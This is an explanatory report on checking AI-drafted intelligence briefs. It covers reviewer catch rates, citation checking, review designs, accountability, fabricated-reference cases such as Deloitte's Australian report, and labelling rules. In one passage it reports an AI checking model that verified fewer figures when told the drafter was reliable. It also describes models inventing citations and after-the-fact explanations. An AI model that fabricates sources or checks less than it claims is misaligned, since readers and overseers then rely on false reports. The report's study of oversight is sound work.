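
Suppose an AI tool writes a brief on Norland with 40 factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The brief will contain two errors on average (40 × 0.05), and the chance that it contains none is about 13% (0.95^40).

A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves an average of 0.4 per brief. Each claim then has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that a brief has no errors is 0.99^40, or about 67%. Review makes an error-free brief about five times as likely, but about a third of briefs still go out with at least one error.

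Checking the brief also takes time. If an analyst needs three hours to draft it by hand and the tool needs ten minutes, the tool saves 170 minutes before checking. If the reviewer then spends three minutes on each of 40 claims, checking takes two hours and the saving falls to 50 minutes.

Accuracy depends most on the assumed catch rate. A reviewer who catches only 40% of the errors leaves 1.2 on average, and the chance of an error-free brief falls to about 30%. The time saved depends most on how long each claim takes to check. It falls to zero at four and a quarter minutes a claim, even before the reviewer corrects anything.

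Real errors also tend to cluster. Suppose the 40 claims come from ten reports, four from each, and the tool misreads 5% of reports so badly that all four claims are wrong. A brief still averages two errors before review, but about 60% of briefs have none and the rest have at least four each. A reviewer who finds one wrong claim should therefore recheck everything from the same report.

Analysts make mistakes too. If 2% of the claims in an unreviewed, hand-drafted brief were wrong, the brief would contain 0.8 errors on average, twice as many as the reviewed AI brief. A fair test would give both drafts the same review.

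Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that anyone who reports time saved should also report the extra errors that got through, and work out how serious an error must be to outweigh the time saved. In the Norland example, skipping the check saves 120 minutes and lets through 1.6 more errors, or 75 minutes saved per extra error. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the average error would take more than 75 minutes to put right. A wrong street name in a background paragraph might not take that long, but a mistake about what a Chinese ship is carrying obviously would.

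Doctors who answer patients' messages online provide some evidence on whether AI drafts save time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts saved about 20 seconds a message in a New York University study. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, from which researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. AI drafts may save more time on a long intelligence brief, because a short message takes little time to write.

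### Do people open the citations?

Three minutes a claim assumes that the reviewer opens the source. Most people in experiments don't.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer. Some saw answers with one or five citations, and others saw answers with none. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and merely resting the mouse on a citation to see its web address counted as a check.

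For some participants, the researchers swapped the links for random ones from other people's questions. These also raised trust, though less than relevant links did. People who checked a random link trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citation. That is mildly encouraging, but people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 4,927 American adults read AI answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. The two experiments may differ because readers can see that a link taken from someone else's question is out of place, but a made-up link on the right subject looks plausible. Most bad citations in AI answers lead to pages on the right topic, so an analyst's position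 is probably closer to that of Li and Aral's participants.

Asking people to judge accuracy may not be enough to make them check the references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students answers from nine AI systems and told them to evaluate the answers' accuracy. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction with most of the systems stayed high.

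These participants had little to lose from a wrong answer. Professional reviewers have more reason to check, but in a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 academic peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. Intelligence analysts work under stricter sourcing rules and may well do better, though nobody seems to have measured this.

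### Errors that look like good work

A reviewer can also read a draft attentively and still miss its errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors used AI drafts to answer 18 patient messages, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors. Medical Economics adds that all but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply. The figure of 13 to 15 must therefore apply to each error separately, which means that only 25% to 35% of the doctors properly corrected any given error. Three quarters of the doctors nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

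Programmers did slightly better in an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people wrote short programs with an AI coding agent, which sometimes produced code with a hidden fault. The faulty code still passed automatic checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). For 79% of the faults they missed, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

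A supervisor who asks a reviewer "are you sure?" will therefore learn little. Asking how thoroughly the reviewer checked may be slightly more useful, because participants rated themselves more thorough on the tasks where they found the fault. Skill also mattered, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden faults and beginners 17%. If the same is true of analysts, an agency that gives the checking to its newest staff will catch fewer errors than it expects.

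Obvious failures made the programmers more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

Reviewers may also struggle to catch errors that are rare, because people who seldom see a target become more likely to miss it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Errors in the Norland brief are rarer still, at 5% of claims, but checking a sentence against a report is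 slower and more deliberate than sorting pictures.

A more accurate tool could therefore make its reviewers less effective. Suppose the tool improves until 99% of its claims are right, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 50% because she so rarely finds an error. The brief now goes out with 0.2 errors on average instead of 0.4. Readers are better off, but only because the tool improved. An agency that still assumed an 80% catch rate would expect only 0.08 errors.

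Adding reviewers does not always solve the problem. When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students, the group missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than the average student. But an agency does not need a majority vote, because any one reviewer can stop a brief. If two reviewers each caught 80% of errors independently, only 4% would get past both. In practice, they would probably miss many of the same errors, particularly if the second reviewer knew that the first had approved the text.

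### Do explanations help?

Developers often try to help reviewers by having the system explain its output, but the results depend on what it displays. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied people checking facts in AI output with an AI assistant's help. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and verdict. Displaying only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

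An explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, whereas a passage from the source lets them judge for themselves. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found that people relied too heavily on AI explanations when checking facts.

General information about the technology seems to have little effect on readers' trust. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's explanation of how AI search works, and it had no effect on trust on average. Colouring uncertain passages lowered trust, even when the display also marked high-confidence passages. Such colours may make readers warier of the whole answer without helping them decide which passages to check.

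A clearer display can even make reviewers overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Users' opinions would therefore probably overstate the value of such a screen to an agency.

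### Five ways to organise the review

The evidence for the main review designs is uneven, and little of it comes from intelligence work.

| Design | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst records her own view first | An older experiment found that people accepted less wrong advice | It does not check the facts in the draft |
| The source passage appears beside the claim | Fact-checkers placed their trust more appropriately | The passage may lack context |
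| Reviewers check key judgements in full and sample the rest | Peer reviewers have proposed something similar; no test found | A clean sample says little about the other claims |
| A second model checks support | AI help raises accuracy mainly where the AI is right | Reviewers may relax after a pass |
| Managers plant errors | More frequent targets in practice material reduced misses | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |

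Recording a view before seeing the AI's answer is mainly a defence against anchoring. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some versions made people think before accepting the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. People using these versions followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked these versions least. An analyst in a hurry may type "likely" just to get to the AI's draft. A written record at least lets her supervisor see whether the AI changed her mind.

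Placing the source passage beside the claim has the best support because it is close to what worked for Jain and colleagues. It also makes checking easier. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, which suggests that people will look at a source if it takes little effort. If the passage cut the time for each claim from three minutes to one, the reviewer could check the whole Norland brief in 40 minutes. She would still need to open the full report for important claims, because the next sentence might show that the order was only a draft.

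Another way to save time is to check only some of the claims. The reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested putting the most effort into the citations that matter most. Suppose ten of the 40 Norland claims support the key judgements. The reviewer checks those ten and six of the others, which takes 48 minutes. If she catches 80% of the errors in what she checks, an average of 0.1 errors remain in the claims that support the key judgements and about 1.3 in the rest.

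This is a sensible use of 48 minutes if she has chosen the right ten claims, but she may wrongly treat a clean sample as proof that the rest is sound. The other 30 claims contain 1.5 errors on average. Each has a 4% chance of being wrong and having its error noticed, so if she samples six, there is a 78% chance (0.96^6) that she finds no errors.

A second model could check whether the sources support each claim, which would help a reviewer decide where to look first. Jain and colleagues found that combining human and AI ratings, according to how confident the AI was, worked better than relying on either alone. But in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which included a test on 122 difficult items, one kind of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. The assistance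 did no clear harm, but it gave little help with the AI's mistakes, which are what a reviewer most needs to find.

The second model's instructions also affect how many errors it catches. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs that another model had supposedly drafted, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model looked up far fewer of the figures and so let a wrong one through in 9 of 40 briefs. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified reduced this only to 7. An agency should therefore avoid telling the checking model that the drafting model is reliable.

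The human reviewer can make the same mistake. The programmers in Dissanayake's study knew that the automatic checks were limited and still missed most of the hidden faults in code that passed them. One precaution would be to withhold the second model's results until the reviewer has finished her own check, then have her look again at any claims the model flagged.

Of the five designs, only planting errors measures the catch rate directly. Suppose a manager plants 20 false claims across several briefs and the reviewer finds 12, a catch rate of 60%. If the reviewer also finds three real errors, there were probably about five (3 ÷ 0.6), so about two remain. With 20 planted errors, the 60% is accurate to about 21 percentage points either way, so the manager would need to repeat the exercise many times before judging an individual.

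Feedback may also keep reviewers alert. In a second experiment by Epping and colleagues, on a medical crowdsourcing platform, participants received feedback on only some images. When the share of cancerous cells in those images was raised from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback, where the share stayed at 20%. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had performed. Practice could explain some of that improvement.

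Planted errors need to resemble real ones. In Lijo's tests, the AI reviewer caught 89% of errors that put one company's figure under another's name, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A manager who planted an obvious error, such as a wrong capital city, would overestimate how well her staff catch real ones. Changing "the minister has seen the order" to "the minister has signed the order" would be a better test. She must also remove every planted error before the brief reaches a minister.

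### What the brief leaves out

All of these checks except the analyst's own first view start from the draft, so they are poor at catching omissions. If the Norland brief leaves out the newspaper's denial and the border guard's report about Post 7, even a reviewer who catches every false claim will find nothing in the draft that points to them. A manager can't measure this weakness by planting false claims.

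Medical evidence suggests that omissions are common in AI summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records and reported missing information more often than hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' evaluation of 12,999 sentences, in which the omission rate was 3.45% and the hallucination rate 1.47%. Clinicians also omit information. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI's summary received a higher rating than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not omitted important information.

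A reviewer can look for omissions by learning what a tool usually leaves out. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, software that writes up medical consultations most often omits patients' social circumstances, the symptoms they describe and normal findings. The paper suggests that doctors should concentrate on these when they review a note. In intelligence, the equivalent of a normal finding is a report that nothing unusual is happening. A satellite picture that shows no barriers at the crossing is evidence against a closure, but a tool summarising "signs of closure" could easily leave it out.

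The reviewer can also work in the opposite direction, from the reports to the brief. Before reading the brief, she could list what she expects it to contain, such as any official denial, the guards' leave and the state of the trade talks. This is another reason for an analyst to record her own view first. The reviewer's list will not include anything she has not thought of, so she also needs to read some of the reports the brief does not cite.

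Picking those reports at random would rarely work. If the collection holds 40,000 reports and one is decisive, a random sample of 50 has about a 0.1% chance of including it. The reviewer would do better to read the passages that narrowly missed selection. Suppose the system gave the model the ten highest-ranked passages, and the report on Post 7 ranked 31st. A reviewer who read the next 30 passages would reach it and, if she knew that Post 7 was the main crossing, would see why it mattered. Reading them at a minute each would reduce the time saved on the brief from 50 minutes to 20. She can do this only if the system keeps a list of the passages it found but did not use.

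## Who answers for an assessment that a machine helped to write?

Suppose an AI tool shortens the customs official's report to "an official has seen the closure order" and omits that the order was an unsigned draft. The analyst and her reviewer both miss the omission. The agency tells the minister that a closure is "highly likely", the minister spends £8 million preparing another route, and the crossing stays open. The analyst can say that the tool dropped the caveat, the reviewer can say that the endnote led to a real report, and the supplier can say that it tells customers to check the output. All three may be right, but the minister still wouldn't know who should explain the mistake.

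### What accountability requires

Many scholars of public administration start from a definition of accountability that the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens gave in 2007. He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an employer. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

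A language model cannot be the actor in such a relationship. If someone asks why it dropped the caveat, it will generate an explanation, but this is newly written text that may not describe what caused the omission. Nobody can discipline the model either. The agency can switch it off, as West Midlands Police did with Copilot, but that is a precaution and does not settle who should have prevented the error.

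Under this definition, an agency that promises only that "a human remains accountable" must also specify who can question that person, what information the questioner will have and what consequences may follow. MPs could question the chief constable of West Midlands, for example, but he did not yet know about the Copilot search.

### From the analyst to the minister

The analyst can explain which reports she opened and why she accepted the sentence, but not why the search ranked one report tenth and another 31st, and she probably didn't choose the tool. Her reviewer answers for approving the text. A reviewer who doesn't know that a model drafted it may check it like a colleague's work, looking for weak arguments rather than caveats the model left out. The reviewer therefore needs to know that AI was used, even if the minister doesn't.

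The head of the agency decides which tool to buy and how many briefs each analyst must produce. If a brief has 40 claims and each takes three minutes to check, an analyst can fully check four briefs in an eight-hour day. If her manager expects eight, she must leave at least half the claims unchecked, however careful she is. The Cipher Brief argues that agencies built their standards for sourcing and confidence around human work, and that redesigning them is a job for leaders rather than technical staff. That seems right, because analysts don't control how much time they have to check claims.

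The supplier usually answers to the agency through a contract. American law requires the Director of National Intelligence to have policies on how agencies set performance objectives for the AI they buy and enforce those objectives by contract, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026). A performance objective needs a number to be useful, because a promise of "high-quality answers" would give the agency little to enforce. If a supplier promised that 95% of citations would support their claims, and a random check of 400 citations found 40 that did not, the agency would have good evidence of a breach.

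The minister answers for the decision. If the agency had written only "likely" in the brief, spending the £8 million would have been the minister's own mistake, because the chance would have been too low to justify the cost. But the agency wrote "highly likely", so the minister had good reason to spend the money, and the agency should explain why its estimate was too high.

### The problem of many hands

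In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible, and each can truthfully claim to have played a small part. AI adds to the people who contribute, because they now include the supplier's engineers and the staff who set up the search, most of whom will never hear of Norland.

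Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, which is simple, but the people who made the mistake may barely notice. It can hold the person at the top responsible for everything below, even if she never saw the brief. It can blame every member of the team equally, which is unfair to a reviewer who objected. Or it can judge each person by their contribution. This is usually the fairest, but the forum has to know who did what. If the analyst revised the model's draft six times and the agency kept only the final version, nobody can reconstruct who contributed what.

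Reviewers who cannot reconstruct how an assessment was made may blame whoever was closest to the error. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account (2019), the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of a system that the operator had limited control over. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control of the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

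A later example shows why the idea is persuasive and where it can go too far. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber had no criminal liability, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she was partly responsible. The US transport safety board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

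An analyst who reviews AI drafts has a similar job, because she watches for rare faults in text that is usually right. The experiment with doctors' messages suggests that she will probably miss some of them. An agency that knows this and relies on review alone is choosing in advance to let her take the blame for the faults she misses.

### Does a signature make people careful?

The main reply to Elish is that somebody has to sign the assessment. If designers, managers and suppliers share responsibility, each may leave the checking to someone else. An analyst who knows her name will be on the assessment has a reason to open the source report.

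Some experimental evidence supports this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Having to justify other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same effect. An agency that asks analysts mainly about deadlines should therefore not expect a signature to make them more careful.

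Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. When they know that person's views, they tend to shift towards those views. If the Norland analyst knows that the minister expects a closure, having to sign the brief could make her more willing to accept "highly likely".

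A named signatory is still better than none, as long as she has the time to check the brief, access to the sources and the authority to refuse to sign. Without these, her signature helps an inquiry find someone to blame but does little to prevent errors.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Two official reports published in 2025 cited works that do not exist. One was a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the computer system that penalises Australian jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published it in July. Deloitte's contract was worth about A$440,000.

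Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment, and told the press.

Deloitte issued a corrected version in early October and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The new version kept only 127 of the original 141 references. In it, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through a service that the department licensed and hosted. Deloitte therefore had to answer for the output of a tool that its client had provided.

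The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. But Rudge observed that the new version often replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. The language models that Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation could make the same kind of mistake, but here people appear to have made it during the correction. Some of the claims may still be true, but finding sources after reaching a conclusion is a poor way to test it.

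### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US presidential commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of the cited studies did not appear to exist. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as lead author of a paper on adolescent anxiety that she said she had not written. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools.

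The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues". The health department corrected the references and said the substance of the report was the same. Neither publicly confirmed that anyone had used AI. The Associated Press reported that Kennedy would not give details about who wrote the report. No official is known to have been sanctioned.

The two cases ended differently mainly because of who could demand an answer. Deloitte's client could ask for its money back, and Deloitte eventually disclosed its use of AI and repaid money. The commission reported to the White House, which had an interest in defending the report. Journalists could embarrass the commission but could not make it name an author.

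Even in the Australian case, the department that accepted and published the report faced no comparable penalty. Neither outcome did much to discourage officials from accepting more reports with unchecked references.

The people who found the errors had no official role in either report. They could find them because both reports were public and listed their sources. A secret assessment has no outside readers, so an invented reference would be found only if someone with the right clearance noticed it and had time to look it up.

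### The Derbyshire detective

In October 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating a Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. The officer allegedly used AI to create policy decisions (recorded choices about how to run a case), assess and manage risk, and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The officer also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal data. Derbyshire Constabulary referred the matter on 23 June after an internal review. The investigation began in August and covers the officer's use of Copilot from May 2025 to June 2026, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026). There has been no finding, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

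HuffPost Greece, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the allegation concerns "decision logs". Detectives keep these logs to record their reasons for each step of an investigation, so that a court can hold them to account. Defence lawyers may later examine the logs. If Copilot supplied a reason that the officer never had, the log would explain the decision well but misstate the officer's reasons. If the officer had already decided and only asked Copilot to tidy the wording, the log could still be accurate. The published allegations do not specify which use of Copilot investigators suspect.

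A separate criminal inquiry, which became public in June, concerns another officer who allegedly used AI to "create evidential material". Henrys reports in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* that prosecutors were in contact with defence teams and courts in affected cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* reports that nobody had been arrested, and that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements with AI because of doubts about its reliability.

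Derbyshire's rules may have been hard to follow. The force authorised Copilot for drafting reports and summarising information but banned officers from entering any operational, sensitive or personal data. An officer could summarise a new policy under those rules, but it is difficult to see how a detective could summarise a live case, since almost everything in the file would be operational or personal. This affects how much blame belongs to the force when officers enter case material, though it would not excuse using AI to invent reasons.

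The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), has raised a concern close to Elish's argument. It told police chiefs in October that officers who believed they were doing the right thing could face misconduct proceedings, and even dismissal, because they did not know what their force allowed. It asked for clear rules, regular reminders and practical training in using AI. The IOPC investigates individual officers, and at the time it was running two independent investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, while forces were handling other cases themselves.

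### American rules on responsibility and labels

American agencies briefly had an explicit rule about warning readers. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also called National Security Memorandum 25, came with a framework for managing AI risks. The framework prohibited agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless it carried enough warning for readers to recognise this. An analyst could probably have avoided the rule by rewriting a few sentences, because the analysis would no longer have rested solely on AI.

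That framework is almost certainly no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". In July an official web page still listed the 2024 framework alongside the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, but the page may have been out of date.

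The new memorandum's "Accountability" section makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI is not used for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and that its use respects civil liberties and privacy. It does not make them responsible for the accuracy of an assessment. Another section requires AI systems to be reliable. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, so a supplier could in principle lose its contract over persistent errors.

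EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. For intelligence analysis, the larger gap may be the detail that officials have yet to publish. The memorandum ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. No public version appears to exist, and there is also a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out a new labelling rule.

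The most relevant text is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive that binds the US intelligence agencies. It makes personnel "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI. They must also be able to challenge and reject AI recommendations. Each agency must have a process for establishing who is accountable when a system's output is inaccurate, so the directive does not place all responsibility on the analyst.

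Directive 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark. This requirement is broader than the 2024 rule, but agencies need not tell recipients if security, operations or the protection of sources and methods prevents it. It also exempts unmodified AI tools that anyone can use free of charge on the same terms. If the analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo used such a tool, the directive would not have required a label. It might not have bound that analyst's command anyway, since it covers the intelligence agencies rather than the whole military.

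Directive 505 is probably still in force. ODNI signed it three days before the Biden administration ended and later made technical amendments to reflect orders by President Trump, but kept the clauses on accountability and labels. Its authority comes from statute and an older executive order, not from the 2024 memorandum. The White House also told agencies to update their policies after it issued new guidance, which suggests that those policies remain in force until they are updated. However, the directive relies on the 2024 memorandum for its risk assessments and, by its own description, advances that memorandum's goals, so someone could argue that it counts as "associated guidance" and has lapsed too.

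The directive may also have no one to enforce it. It makes the intelligence community's chief AI officer the accountable official, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job.

No statute appears to require disclosure of AI use in intelligence products. The law on AI policies for the agencies, which Congress amended in December 2025, covers testing, documentation and audits, and requires agency heads to track how well their systems perform, but it does not require anyone to tell readers that AI helped to write an assessment. A citation standard from December 2024 comes closer. According to Federal News Network, it sets out how analysts should cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services. But a reader could not tell from a citation for one item that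 a model also drafted the argument.

The Senate's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 would order a review of the agencies' policies for labelling information that AI has generated or modified, and would require labels on AI output used for lethal targeting, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. LegiScan's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists the committee's written report of 5 August as the latest action, so neither provision was law at that point. The House version would write the post of chief AI officer into law.

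### British rules and guidance

Britain has published no equivalent of Directive 505. The government's AI Playbook (2025) advises departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, but it is only guidance. Under a separate transparency standard, departments must publish records of some algorithmic tools, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The Data Protection Act 2018 restricts significant decisions about individuals made by a machine alone, including in the intelligence services. This would not cover an assessment of Norland's border, which isn't a decision about an individual. The British analytic standards require analysts to record their methods, which an agency could reasonably read to include the use of AI.

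The police have a mixture of advice and binding rules. In 2023 chief constables endorsed a voluntary national covenant on using AI responsibly. According to Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*, advice from the courts service says that a person must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output. But the statutory standards of behaviour require officers to follow their force's policies. Breaching a local policy on Copilot can therefore end a detective's career, although the force faces no direct penalty for departing from the national principles that should shape that policy.

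| Text | Status | What it requires for AI-assisted analysis |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, October 2024 | Almost certainly rescinded | A warning if analysis rests solely on AI |
| US memorandum, June 2026 | In force | Agency heads answer for civil liberties and privacy |
| Directive 505 | Binding on US agencies; probably still in force | Staff stay accountable; recipients get a label, with exceptions |
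| US statute on AI policies | In force | Policies on testing, documentation and audits; no label for readers |
| Senate bill for 2027 | Not law at last record | A review of labelling policies; labels for lethal targeting |
| UK AI Playbook | Guidance | Meaningful human control |
| UK police covenant | Voluntary commitment | Responsible and transparent use |
| UK police force policies | Binding on officers through conduct rules | Varies by force |

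Even the binding American rules are mainly enforceable from inside the government. The June memorandum expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

### What a label tells the reader

Suppose the Norland brief carries the words "Produced with the assistance of AI". The minister learns that a model was involved and could ask how. But the same words would fit both a brief in which the model only corrected the spelling and one in which it chose the sources and drafted the key judgement. They also don't show whether anyone opened the citations.

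Readers may wrongly guess how much of the work AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some of them labelled as AI-generated. People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers attribute this to readers assuming that AI had done all the work. A minister who reacted the same way would discount a carefully checked brief as much as a careless one.

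Labels can also discourage analysts from admitting that they used AI. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who did not, so an analyst who wants the minister to believe her has a reason to keep quiet. They also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. Disclosure is therefore still the better choice for an analyst who expects to be found out, but an analyst working on a secret network may not expect to be.

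A missing label can also mislead, because a minister who sees labels on some AI-assisted briefs may assume that a person wrote all the others. But under Directive 505, an unlabelled product might contain output from a free public chatbot or fall under the security exception. The phrase "substantially influenced" is also hard to apply. A search tool that selects ten reports out of 40,000 may shape the conclusion more than a model that rewrites the final text, but an analyst is more likely to count the rewriting as AI assistance.

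An assessment should still be labelled if AI helped to write it, since readers may otherwise take a machine draft for a colleague's work, but the label needs to include more. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* recommends giving decision-makers technical information in layers, so that the assessment remains readable and the details are available to anyone who wants them.

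For the Norland brief, the first layer might read: "An AI tool selected the sources and drafted paragraphs 4 to 9. An analyst wrote the key judgements before seeing the draft and checked every source behind them." A second layer for the reviewer could list the claims nobody checked and the reports the search ranked too low to use. The minister could then see that a person had made the key judgements and that some of the background was less certain.

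Such a note would also make it easier to divide responsibility if something went wrong. The analyst would answer for the key judgements, and her manager for letting paragraphs 4 to 9 go out with less checking. But the people writing the note may later have to defend the brief. An analyst under pressure could write that she had checked every source when she had opened only three, and the minister could not tell from reading it.

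## What would an auditor need to see, and who is allowed to look?

Software could record which reports the analyst opened, so nobody would have to rely on her own note. This would be part of an audit log, a lasting record of what people asked a system, what it retrieved and produced, and what they did with the result. The auditor might work for the agency, an inspector general or a parliamentary committee. His findings depend on what the agency kept and whether the law lets him see it.

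### The record behind one key judgement

Suppose the agency told the minister on 3 December that Norland was "highly likely" to close the crossing before the end of the month, and the crossing stayed open. The table uses invented entries to show what an auditor would want to see for that judgement.

| Field | Entry in the Norland record | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | "Summarise the evidence that Norland will close the crossing", plus the agency's standing instructions to the model | Did the wording favour one answer? |
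| Model and version | The exact release and settings of the model and the search program | Had the agency tested this version? |
| Collection searched | 40,000 reports, as they stood at 9 a.m. | Could the system have found the decisive report? |
| Passages retrieved and rejected | The ten passages the model received and the next 90 in order; a report that the minister had shelved the order ranked 14th | Did the search miss the evidence, or did the model ignore it? |
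| Raw output | "An official has seen the closure order [1]. Norland is likely to close the crossing." | Did the error come from the tool or from a person? |
| Analyst's edits | At 10:52 she changed "likely" to "highly likely" and gave a reason | Who chose the final wording, and why? |
| Map from claims to sources | A link from each sentence to the lines of the report behind it | Does the evidence support the claim? |
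| Reviewer's checks | He confirmed the endnote number but did not open the report | What did the review cover? |
| Sign-off | Name, time, the exact text and any dissent | Who answers for this version? |

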